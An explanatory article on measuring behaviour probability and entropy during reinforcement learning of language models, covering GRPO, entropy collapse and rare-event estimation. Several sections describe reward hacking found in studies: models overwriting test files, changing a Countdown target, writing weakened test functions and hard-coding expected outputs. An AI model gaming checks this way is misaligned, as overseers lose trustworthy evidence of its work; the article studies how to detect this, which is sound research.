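# Behaviour probability and output entropy as diagnostics during reinforcement learning of language models

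## What reinforcement learning changes in a language model, and why the reward curve is not enough

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each one, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. Developers apply it to large language models after the initial training on text, mostly to improve reasoning, coding and tool use. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program sets the reward, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running tests on submitted code. Developers monitor such a run mainly through its reward curve, which plots average reward against training steps.

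The reward curve shows how often outputs earn reward, but not how they earn it or how much they still differ from one another. Two other measurements help show this. The behaviour rate is the probability that an output shows a behaviour chosen in advance, whether wanted, such as a correct solution, or unwanted, such as tampering with a test. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs. Both describe the probability distribution that the model's text is drawn from, which training changes directly.

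### From next-token probabilities to whole outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The system samples one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this process in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model, which gives each action its probability. A rollout is a complete output sampled from the policy during training.

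The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. If a three-token answer has token probabilities 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9, the policy produces that answer with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.315. For long outputs, the product can become too small for a computer to represent accurately, so software adds the natural logarithms of the token probabilities instead. In this example, the log-probability of the answer is −0.36 − 0.69 − 0.11 = −1.16.

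Any particular long output is very improbable, even for a confident model. A text of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.99, comes up about once in 23,000 samples. A behaviour such as "solves the problem" covers a huge set of texts, and its rate is the sum of their probabilities. Training can double that rate while every text in the set stays rare.

### One step of GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for this kind of training. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each prompt in a batch, the system samples a group of rollouts from the current policy, 64 of them in DeepSeek's own experiment, and scores each one. It then converts every reward r into an advantage, a number for how much better or worse the rollout did than its group:

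advantage = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two rollouts in a group of eight are correct and earn 1, while the other six earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves for every group. In GRPO, the effect of a reward of 1 depends on what the other rollouts for the same prompt earned. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been about +2.65.

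In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his book on post-training, Lambert reduces policy-gradient algorithms to one product, the advantage times the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled token more likely. A positive advantage raises the token's log-probability and a negative one lowers it. With a single reward at the end of the output, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a mistaken step in a solution that ends correctly is reinforced as much as the good steps around it. Because next-token probabilities must sum to 1, raising one token's probability lowers the total probability of the others.

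Two restraints limit how far the policy moves. Training systems often take several gradient steps on one batch of rollouts, and each step moves the policy further from the version that produced them. Clipping limits this movement using the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. A token stops contributing to the update once its ratio rises above 1 + ε if its advantage is positive, or falls below 1 − ε if its advantage is negative. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives an example with the usual setting of ε = 0.2. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it is clipped, while the limit for a token at 0.9 would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Because the limit is proportional, it restricts rare tokens far more than common ones, which matters later for entropy. Clipping has no effect when a system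 takes only one update per batch, as DeepSeek did, because the ratio is still exactly 1.

The other restraint is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, multiplied by a coefficient (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*). *DAPO* omits the penalty, arguing that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway, and Lambert notes that many codebases for reasoning training now switch it off. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective pulls the policy back toward its earlier behaviour.

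### Learning depends on what the model samples

GRPO can reward only the outputs that it samples. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so any output could in principle be sampled. But *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that many correct answers are so improbable that finite sampling never produces them. If a single rollout succeeds with probability s, a group of n contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For a group of 16, that is 15% when s = 0.01 and 1.6% when s = 0.001, in which case the prompt will usually produce no correct rollout to learn from.

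Training can raise the probability of an answer the model never samples, because all prompts share the same parameters and success on one can change behaviour on another. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a study of training without answer labels, followed 3,795 problems that the initial model failed in all eight tries. During training, the model solved about 65% of them at least once. Some of these successes are surely luck, since a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem fails eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time, and would eventually solve it over a long run of repeated attempts. But average accuracy on the same problems also rose, to a cumulative 49% or so, which is more than luck alone would give.

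Even when a prompt's rollouts include a success, the model can learn from their rewards only if those rewards differ. If all eight rollouts are correct, each reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight are wrong. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) shows that only the drift penalty then remains in the objective, and it does not favor any rollout over another. Without a drift penalty, the group contributes nothing to the update.

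These zero-signal groups are common. *Selective Rollout* (2026) measured about 40% of rollouts with zero advantage in one agent-training setup, and explains that they shrink the gradient as well as waste computation. The loss is an average over the batch, so a rollout with zero advantage adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the divisor. If half the batch has zero advantage, the effective gradient is half as large. The problem can grow as the model improves, because more prompts then get only correct rollouts. In *DAPO*, the share of such prompts kept rising during training. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that the share of prompts with only wrong rollouts had a strong negative correlation with model performance across checkpoints (r = −0.86). But a weaker model fails more prompts outright anyway, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the poor performance came from the missing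 signal.

### Entropy and pass@k

Whether rollouts in a group can differ at all depends on how spread out the policy is. The standard measure of spread is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all possible outcomes, and using natural logarithms gives entropy in nats. Suppose only three next tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their terms in the sum are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the entropy is 0.80 nats. Three equally likely tokens would give the maximum, ln 3 or 1.10 nats. If training shifts the probabilities to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, entropy falls to 0.11 nats, and the third token goes from appearing once in ten draws to once in a hundred. Most training systems log token entropy, which is the average of this quantity over the positions in sampled rollouts. Sequence entropy instead measures the spread over whole outputs and is much harder to obtain.

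Reinforcement learning researchers used entropy before it was applied to language models. Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested a learning rule that sought both high entropy and high reward, and found that it did especially well on hierarchically organised tasks. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) added the policy's entropy to the training objective and reported better exploration, because the term discouraged the policy from settling too early on a poor deterministic strategy. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), policy-gradient methods tend to reduce a policy's uncertainty unless something in the objective opposes this. *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Taricco, 2026), a review of this work, reports that entropy in RLVR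 has become a training signal and a diagnostic as well as a regulariser.

A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) estimates it by sampling more than k answers and counting the correct ones. Suppose a model gives ten answers to a problem and two are correct. Of the 120 ways to pick three of the ten, 56 contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. The estimate of pass@1 is 0.2.

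If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the checker is flawless, the reward curve estimates pass@1 on the training prompts. It doesn't show pass@k for larger k, where the base model can outperform the trained one even if its pass@1 is lower. Wu and colleagues compared a base model with a version trained by RLVR on a leg-counting task. With one attempt per question, the trained model succeeded on 28% of questions and the base model on 4%. With 1,024 attempts per question, the base model reached 40% and the trained model 30%.

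### Three runs and their reward curves

Two coding runs could both start at an average reward of 0.3 and reach 0.9 after 500 steps. By the end of the first run, 90% of rollouts contain working programs. In the second, only 20% do, and another 70% overwrite the test file so that every test passes. The reward program returns 1 for both working programs and tampering, so the two reward curves are the same. GRPO also raises the log-probabilities of the tampering just as it would for a real solution. Getting a high reward through a flaw in the reward program, without doing the task, is called reward hacking.

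*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small environment in which some models learn the task and others learn to cheat. The model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, and it can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that checks the answer. The training reward depends on whether the check passes. A second reward, not used in training, tests the expression against the original problem. Of eight models trained this way without further preparation, six got better at the arithmetic and two learned to exploit the check. One of the two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up cheating in about 60% of its outputs, always by changing the target to a number it could reach. The training reward is the same for these outputs as for honest solutions. They can be distinguished by measuring a behaviour rate, the share of rollouts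 that pass the check but fail the second test.

A held-out score can also signal a problem. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) shows training accuracy climbing steeply on two reasoning tasks while test accuracy stagnates or fluctuates. But such a gap doesn't identify the behaviour responsible, and it appears only once the behaviour is common enough to move an average. A hack present in 1% of rollouts adds at most 0.01 to the mean reward, which ordinary variation between batches easily hides. Counting the behaviour directly is more sensitive, as in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which sorts rollouts from coding runs into correct, hacking and other, and tracks the three shares step by step. This requires a reliable way to recognise the behaviour, which the next section covers.

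In a third run, reward has stayed at 0.5 for hundreds of steps. The model may be solving each prompt in about half of its rollouts, in which case each group is split about evenly between success and failure and gives GRPO a strong training signal. Alternatively, the rollouts for each prompt may have become near copies of one another, so that the model always solves half of the prompts and always fails the other half. Every group is then a zero-signal group, and learning has stopped with half the task unsolved. Entropy is likely to be far lower in the second case, though average reward is 0.5 in both.

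*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning runs, describes how learning stalls when probability concentrates on favoured phrasings and first guesses, making the rollouts in a group more alike until their rewards stop differing. Rewards can also stop differing while entropy stays high, because a group of eight rollouts can fail in eight different ways on a problem that is too hard, leaving no learning signal. The paper therefore goes too far when it calls the fall in entropy and the loss of differing rewards the same failure. The reason to log entropy next to the reward is to tell these cases apart. Low entropy can also mean that a model has mastered its task and answers in much the same way each time. *Long-MDR* (2026), on training research agents, therefore diagnoses entropy collapse only when a sustained fall in entropy coincides with a plateau in reward.

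## How the two quantities are measured during a run

Developers estimate the behaviour rate because too many outputs can show a given behaviour to add up all their probabilities. They can count the behaviour in sampled outputs or use the probabilities the model assigns to particular texts. The second method can take less computation or measure rarer behaviours, but its result depends on the choice of texts. Entropy has an exact formula, but the value in a training log also depends on several settings.

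### Counting the behaviour in rollouts

Training already generates rollouts, so estimating how often a behaviour occurs only requires labelling them. A rule or a classifier labels each rollout 1 if it shows the behaviour being tracked and 0 if it doesn't. The average of these labels is the estimated rate.

Even a simple hack can be counted under different rules. In one of Deng and colleagues' coding environments, the prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution but doesn't show the function, so the model can write its own. A program earns full reward if it passes either the real tests or the model's version. Deng and colleagues call a model-written test function harmful if it accepts a placeholder program that only returns 0, rejects the reference solution, or is strictly weaker than the real tests. They count any rollout with a harmful function as a hack,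 even if the hack fails or the program is correct. The rule in *Countdown-Code* would leave out both cases, because it requires an output to pass the flawed check and fail the true one. Since Deng and colleagues' rule measures attempts and the *Countdown-Code* rule measures unearned reward, they can give quite different rates for the same rollouts.

A rule can also count accidents together with exploits. In a second environment from the same paper, the prompt shows a few example tests, and passing those alone earns full reward. Among rollouts that pass the examples but fail the other tests, ordinary wrong programs are fairly common at first. Programs that clearly hard-code the expected outputs are much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominates training. A developer who counted all of these rollouts would measure a high rate from the start and could miss the early growth of hard-coding.

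If no rule can recognise the behaviour, a developer can use a classifier, often another language model, but its mistakes affect the measured rate. Suppose that one rollout in 1,000 shows the behaviour, and the classifier catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the others. The measured rate is 0.0009 + 0.0100 = 0.0109, about eleven times the true rate, and 92% of the flags are false. A developer who knows these error rates can estimate the true rate by subtracting 0.01 from the measured rate and dividing the result by 0.89. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of training in which a language-model judge gives the reward, uses a simpler correction, subtracting each exploit's rate at step 0 from its later rates so that the judge's initial errors don't count as hacking. This removes a constant error, but not one that grows as the policy's outputs change.

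Even if every rollout were labelled correctly, the estimate of a behaviour's rate would still have sampling error. A behaviour with a rate of 0.001 has a 1.6% chance of appearing at least once in a group of 16 rollouts, and an 87% chance in a batch of 2,048. The batch contains about two cases on average, but often none or four, so the estimate from a single batch is very rough.

Even when a behaviour never appears in a sample, the sample size gives an upper bound on its rate. If the behaviour has rate p, the probability of zero sightings in n independent rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Zero sightings in 2,048 rollouts give a 95% upper bound of about 0.0015. For a group of 16, the bound is about 0.17, and a behaviour that occurs in one rollout out of ten has about a 19% chance of not appearing.

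These figures assume independent rollouts, but rollouts for the same prompt tend to be similar. A batch of 2,048 might contain 128 prompts with 16 rollouts each. If the policy shows the behaviour half the time on one prompt in 500 and never on the rest, the average rate is still 0.001. But the batch includes such a prompt only 23% of the time, so the chance of seeing the behaviour falls from 87% to 23%. In this case, sampling more prompts helps far more than sampling more rollouts per prompt.

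The training prompts also change from batch to batch, so the measured rate can move when the policy hasn't. A probe set, a fixed set of prompts kept out of training, avoids this but requires extra sampling. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* uses a fixed evaluation set similarly. Every 10 steps, the policy answers each of the same 100 problems twice. Training produces 2,560 rollouts over those 10 steps, so the evaluation adds about 8% to the sampling. But 200 outputs are too few to measure rare behaviours well. A behaviour with a rate of 0.001 appears in only 18% of such evaluations, and when a behaviour doesn't appear at all, the upper bound on its rate is still 1.5%. The paper dates the onset of an exploit from a rise in its rate of at least 0.05, or ten outputs out of 200, that lasts for two consecutive evaluations.

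### Scoring a reference text

Log-probabilities can reveal changes in outputs that are far too rare to count in samples. The developer places a text that shows the behaviour after the prompt and runs the model over it once to get the text's log-probability. Because nothing is sampled, the result has no sampling error. If the text's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, its log-probability rises by 6.9.

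This method scores only one text, but the same behaviour can appear in many different texts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two sentences that contain the same dangerous instructions with the ingredients in a different order. Scoring one sentence misses the other. The score can even fall while the behaviour becomes more common. Suppose a policy shows a behaviour in 30% of its outputs, using wording A in 20% and wording B in 10%. After some training, it uses A in 1% and B in 59%. The behaviour rate has doubled to 60%, but the log-probability of A has fallen from −1.6 to −4.6.

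Jones and colleagues compared this measure with two others when testing whether prompts could get harmful instructions from a model. The first was the probability of a key word, given the prompt and the beginning of the harmful sentence. This also takes a single pass and gives higher probabilities, but it assumes an attacker can write the start of the model's answer. The second was the share of sampled outputs that contained the key word anywhere. This was closest to what they wanted to measure, but it required 100 outputs per prompt, and 500 for some of the rarer cases.

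Log-probability also falls with length, because each added token multiplies the text's probability by a number below 1. EleutherAI's study *reward hacking indicators* measured this for passages of reasoning that lead toward an exploit. Under the model it tracked, a version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, the average log-probability was −15.8 for the first five words and −145.9 for the first 100. Dividing by the number of tokens makes texts of different lengths easier to compare, but the result is no longer the logarithm of the text's probability. The division is unnecessary when comparing one text across checkpoints (saved versions of the model), because its length stays the same.

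EleutherAI also tested whether the log-probability of example exploits could predict which types of exploit a model would go on to learn. It measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen exploit type that did emerge gets a higher score than one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and the log-probabilities scored 0.50 and 0.45. These results may understate how well reference texts can predict exploits. The example exploits came straight after the prompt, without the reasoning that this model normally writes first, so the test measured how likely the model was to write an exploit without reasoning, which it would seldom do.

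A policy's wording can also change while its behaviour stays the same. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) defines language drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's outputs. The paper proves that RLVR puts no upper limit on this drift when only the final answer is rewarded, because the reasoning before the answer can change freely as long as the answer stays correct. Supervised fine-tuning does impose a limit, because it trains the model to reproduce a fixed set of texts.

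The proof shows what RLVR permits, but not how much drift a real run produces. Sullivan and Koller trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on school mathematics problems with RLVR and with fine-tuning, using five random seeds for each method. They cut off the trained models' reasoning at different points and had other models guess the final answer from the fragment, without seeing the problem. For Llama and Gemma, the guesses were worse on reasoning from the RLVR models than from the fine-tuned ones, which suggests more drift. Separate RLVR runs of the same model were also worse at guessing from one another's reasoning, so each run seems to have drifted in its own direction. Qwen showed almost no extra drift. It could already solve many of the problems, and much of its gain came from learning to stop after its first answer. The evidence is limited to one dataset and models of 1 to 1.5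 billion parameters, far smaller than those leading developers train.

Sullivan and Koller did not score reference texts, so the following points about this estimator are inferences. If a policy's wording drifts, a reference text in the old wording becomes less probable, so the log-probability curve would fall even if the policy shows the behaviour as often as before. If the wording drifts differently in each run, a text that works well in one run may work badly in the next. One safeguard is to collect new reference texts from recent rollouts that show the behaviour, then score all saved checkpoints on both the old and the new texts. If the old texts become less probable while the new ones become more probable, the wording has probably changed.

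### Estimating rates too small to count

Direct counting gives little information about rates well below 1/n. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that the sample average is then almost always zero, whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. One remedy is importance sampling. It draws samples from a different distribution, q, in which the behaviour is more common, and then weights each sample to correct for the change:

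rate under p = average over samples from q of [behaviour × p(sample) / q(sample)]

Here p is the policy's original distribution, and "behaviour" is 1 if the sample shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Suppose a certain opening has probability 0.2 under q but 0.0001 under p. An output that starts this way and shows the behaviour then adds 0.0005 to the count instead of 1.

Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling on very small language models, with one to four layers. They drew prompts at random and estimated how often a chosen rare token would be the model's top prediction. They ran about 4.3 billion prompts to establish the true rates, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only 65,536. Importance sampling was the most accurate. A second approach, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolates into its tail, was less accurate but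 still better than plain sampling. These experiments differ greatly from RLVR, where the behaviour may depend on thousands of tokens, and Wu and Hilton list the restriction to single tokens as a main limitation.

Later work on the same task, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), found that the two approaches err in opposite directions. Importance sampling often returns exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it never finds a prompt that triggers them, while extrapolation from activations tends to overestimate. The paper proposes a third method, multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. An event with probability 10⁻⁶ might involve passing six thresholds, with one sample in ten passing each. At every threshold, the method discards the samples that fail, then copies and varies the rest so that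 it has enough to estimate the probability of passing the next one. Multilevel splitting mostly did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but extrapolation could do better when underestimates counted much more. A developer watching for a dangerous behaviour may reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate its probability.

For longer outputs, a developer can apply importance sampling by supplying the first words of the output. EleutherAI did this with coding problems that had known flaws in their automatic checkers and hints about those flaws in their prompts. The group fine-tuned a copy of the model on solutions that exploited the flaws but contained no reasoning. It then had the copy reason about the problems, used the first words of that reasoning to start the tracked model's output, and let the tracked model write the rest. It weighted each successful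 exploit by the probability of its opening under the tracked model, divided by the probability under the copy. Longer openings produced more exploits (18.6% at 100 words, compared with 4.1% at five), but the tracked model was much less likely to write the longer openings on its own.

The group compared the resulting estimates with rates from ordinary sampling at successive checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Estimate from forced openings | Rate from ordinary sampling |
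|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0030 |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0045 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |

The estimates for the first three checkpoints are too low by factors of 60 to about 100,000, and the last estimate is above 1, which is impossible for a probability. Importance sampling is correct on average if q can produce every opening that the policy can. But when q rarely produces the openings that matter most, a few samples with very large weights determine the result, and most estimates come out too low. The early estimates were based on between one and ten successful exploits.

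The forced openings were also unrepresentative of most early exploits. They contained reasoning about how to cheat, but at checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploits from ordinary sampling had no exploit-related words in their reasoning. That share had fallen to 17% by checkpoint 44. EleutherAI describes the early exploits without such words as looking accidental.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. Its slope over the first few checkpoints predicted which exploit types would later exceed a rate of 10%, with an AUC of 0.90 at the earlier of two cutoffs and 1.00 at the later one. This is weak evidence because there were only 16 cases, and eight of the ten negative ones came from control models trained on other data, so the test mostly separated models trained on exploits from models that weren't. All the models also learned by supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't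 show whether the trend would give an early warning in reinforcement learning.

Extrapolating across prompts is another way to estimate rare cases. Some prompts are much more likely than others to produce a behaviour, and a large set will include worse prompts than a small one. Jones and colleagues found that −ln p falls roughly as a power of n, where p is the behaviour's probability on the worst prompt expected among n, meaning the one most likely to produce it. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in prompts has reduced −ln p by a third. If this continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 0.002, and the worst of 100,000 about 0.017.

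Jones and colleagues fitted this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, then forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. When they measured the probability of specific harmful sentences, 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts depend heavily on the ten highest-ranking prompts, and they assume that the larger set comes from the same source as the smaller one. They also apply only to a fixed model, so the method can estimate the highest probability at a given checkpoint but can't forecast how further training will change it.

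### Token entropy and sequence entropy

Entropy needs no target behaviour and no labels. At position t in a rollout, the token entropy is

Hₜ = −Σⱼ pₜ,ⱼ ln pₜ,ⱼ

where pₜ,ⱼ is the probability of token j given the prompt and the tokens so far. The logged figure, the average of Hₜ over sampled positions, is on-policy if the current policy produced the rollouts. That stops being true after the first of several updates on one batch. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, deal with this by computing the entropy from the updated policy's probabilities, even though an older version wrote the text.

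Sequence entropy applies the same formula to whole outputs:

H(output | prompt) = −Σ P(output | prompt) ln P(output | prompt)

No system can compute this sum over all possible outputs. But by the chain rule of entropy, the sequence entropy equals the expected sum of the token entropies along a rollout. A developer can estimate the sequence entropy by summing Hₜ over each rollout and averaging the totals across many rollouts for the same prompt. The estimate is noisy when rollouts differ greatly in length.

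Token entropy is an average over tokens and sequence entropy is a sum, so one can change without the other. If rollouts have 1,000 tokens with an average entropy of 0.25 nats, the sequence entropy is 250 nats. If training doubles their length and halves the average, token entropy drops to 0.125 nats, but sequence entropy, which measures the spread over whole outputs, stays at 250 nats. Response length is therefore worth checking whenever token entropy changes.

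### Settings that change the logged number

Temperature is a number that divides the model's scores before the softmax step. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the likeliest tokens. At temperature 1, the earlier three-token example, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, has an entropy of 0.80 nats. At temperature 0.6, the probabilities become 0.86, 0.11 and 0.03, and the entropy falls to 0.48 nats. Two logs of the same model can therefore differ considerably if one uses the probabilities at temperature 1 and the other uses those at a lower sampling temperature.

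Restricting the vocabulary has a similar effect. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With a threshold of 0.9, only the first two tokens in the example remain, and the entropy is 0.53 nats. With a threshold of 0.7, only the first remains and the entropy is zero, although the full distribution hasn't changed. The entropy after restriction describes the samples that the system draws. The full entropy describes the policy, and it overstates how varied the rollouts can be if sampling is restricted during training.

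Researchers also average entropy in different ways. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the total entropy of all tokens in a prompt's rollouts by the number of tokens, so longer rollouts count for more. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) averages first within each rollout and then across rollouts, so each rollout counts equally. For one rollout of 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 nats and another of 900 tokens with an average of 0.1, the first method gives 0.14 nats and the second gives 0.30. Both methods are valid, but the first result can change when rollout lengths change, even if the average entropy within every rollout stays the same.

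Measured entropy also depends on the prompts. Measuring it on training rollouts takes little extra compute, and Hao and colleagues found that the result carried over well to unseen data such as test sets. But an easy batch may give lower entropy than a hard one, and some systems deliberately change the mix by dropping prompts that the policy always solves or always fails. A fixed probe set removes this variation, but the policy has to generate new rollouts for it at each checkpoint, because reusing the old ones would measure the policy's uncertainty along text that it might no longer write.

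An entropy value means little by itself because it depends on so many settings. Xu and colleagues report a starting value of about 0.25 nats for one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, but that isn't a suitable starting value or alarm threshold for other models. Comparing values within a single run is safer, provided the settings stay the same.

### Where the entropy lies in the text

Even with fixed settings, an average does not show which tokens the entropy comes from. Wang and colleagues examined more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, so the next token was almost certain. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672 nats, which is close to the 0.693 of an even choice between two tokens. These high-entropy tokens, which Wang and colleagues call forking tokens, were often words that set the direction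 of the reasoning, such as "however", "because" or "suppose". The low-entropy tokens tended to complete a word, a piece of code or a mathematical expression.

Forking tokens are those where the reasoning could go in different directions. One experiment tested whether they matter by setting their temperature separately from that of the other tokens. Lowering the temperature at forking tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the other tokens did more damage than raising it at forking tokens, and could make the output nonsensical. Variation was therefore useful mainly at forking tokens.

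They then updated the models using only the 20% of tokens in each batch with the highest entropy. For a 32-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 70.7%, compared with 66.6% when training on all tokens. The gain was 3 percentage points for a 14-billion-parameter model and about half a point for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results than training on all of them.

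Softmax helps explain why leaving out so many tokens does little harm. The effect of an update on a token's own score is proportional to 1 minus the token's probability, so a token with probability 0.999 contributes almost nothing even when the update includes it. This does not explain why leaving tokens out improves the larger models. Wang and colleagues suggest that doing so preserves exploration, since overall entropy stayed higher in these runs. Their main evidence comes from Qwen models. A test on a Llama model gave a similar result, but they consider it less convincing because the model's accuracy was so low.

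Because entropy is unevenly distributed across tokens, a stable average can hide a loss of variety at the forking tokens, where variety matters most. For example, if a rollout of 1,000 tokens has 200 forking tokens with an entropy of 1 nat each and 800 other tokens with none, the average is 0.2 nats. If the forking tokens fall to 0.5 nats and the others rise to 0.125, the average is still 0.2, even though the model has become less varied at the forking tokens and more random at tokens that should be nearly certain. Logging percentiles of token entropy alongside the average would reveal this change, since the 90th percentile falls from 1 nat to 0.5 and the median rises from 0 to 0.125.

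## Why a behaviour's probability rises, stalls or falls under training

A rewarded behaviour usually becomes more common, but the speed depends heavily on how common it already is. In the simplest case, a policy has a single prompt and two options. With probability p it shows the target behaviour and receives a reward of 1; otherwise it receives 0.

### One rewarded behaviour

The calculation is easiest in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 when p is 0.5, −4.6 when p is 0.01 and −6.9 when p is 0.001. With two options, the log-odds equal the difference between the two scores that go into the softmax. Training changes those scores, which changes the log-odds and therefore the probability.

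Under a plain policy gradient, an option's score changes on average in proportion to its probability times its advantage. Suppose a rollout earns a reward of 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. If the behaviour has probability p, the average reward is also p, so a rollout that shows the behaviour beats the average by 1 − p. The change in log-odds is therefore proportional to p(1 − p). This is small when the behaviour is rare, because the policy seldom samples it, and when nearly every rollout shows it, because a reward of 1 is then hardly better than average.

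GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1, this is √(p(1 − p)), so the change in log-odds becomes proportional to √(p(1 − p)). *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren et al., 2025) derives the corresponding weights for single rollouts. Each correct rollout gets a weight of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)), and each incorrect one gets p/√(p(1 − p)) in the opposite direction. At p = 0.01, a correct rollout has a weight of 9.95, compared with 0.99 without the division.

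A natural gradient measures the size of a step by how far the output distribution moves, instead of how far the parameters move. In this example, that means dividing the plain gradient by p(1 − p), which leaves a constant. Computing it exactly for a large language model is impractical, but it makes a useful reference point. With a step size of 0.1, the three rules need the following numbers of steps:

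| Update rule | Change in log-odds per step | Steps from p = 0.01 to 0.5 | Steps from p = 0.001 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 0.1 × p(1 − p) | about 1,080 | about 10,100 |
| Advantages divided by standard deviation | 0.1 × √(p(1 − p)) | about 197 | about 632 |
| Natural gradient | 0.1 | about 46 | about 69 |

A behaviour that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to become common under the plain gradient and about three times as long under the square-root rule. Under the natural gradient, it takes 23 more steps.

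Most of the training steps are spent while the behaviour is still rare. The plain gradient takes 1,080 steps to raise the rate from 1% to 50%. About 510 of them raise it from 1% to 2%, and it reaches 10% after about 950. The rate then climbs from 10% to 50% in only 133 steps, and from 50% to 90% in another 133. On an ordinary plot, it looks flat for most of the run and then jumps, although the same rule applied throughout. A sudden takeoff is therefore no evidence that something in the training changed at that moment.

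Plotting the probability as log-odds makes early growth visible. The doubling from 1% to 2% is a rise of 0.70 in log-odds, about the same as going from 50% to 67%. On this scale, growth under the natural gradient is a straight line, while growth under the other two rules still curves upward. But a small sample can hide the growth, because measuring a 1% rate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 9,900 independent rollouts. A curve from a few hundred rollouts may look flat or jagged while the underlying rate doubles.

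All these step counts describe idealised average updates for one prompt, with no clipping and no drift penalty. They also assume groups large enough to contain the behaviour in its true proportion, an assumption that matters greatly for GRPO. With p = 0.001, nearly all groups of 16 contain no success and produce no update. In the occasional group with one success, that success gets an advantage of 3.87, but this only partly makes up for the groups that produce no update. Averaged over all possible groups, the change in log-odds is about 0.0039 times the step size, while the square-root rule gives 0.032 times the step size. With one group of 16 per step, reaching 50% takes roughly 330 steps from p = 0.01 and 2,700 from p = 0.001. When groups seldom contain even one success, GRPO's growth is again nearly proportional to p, and its normalisation improves on the plain gradient only by a constant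 factor.

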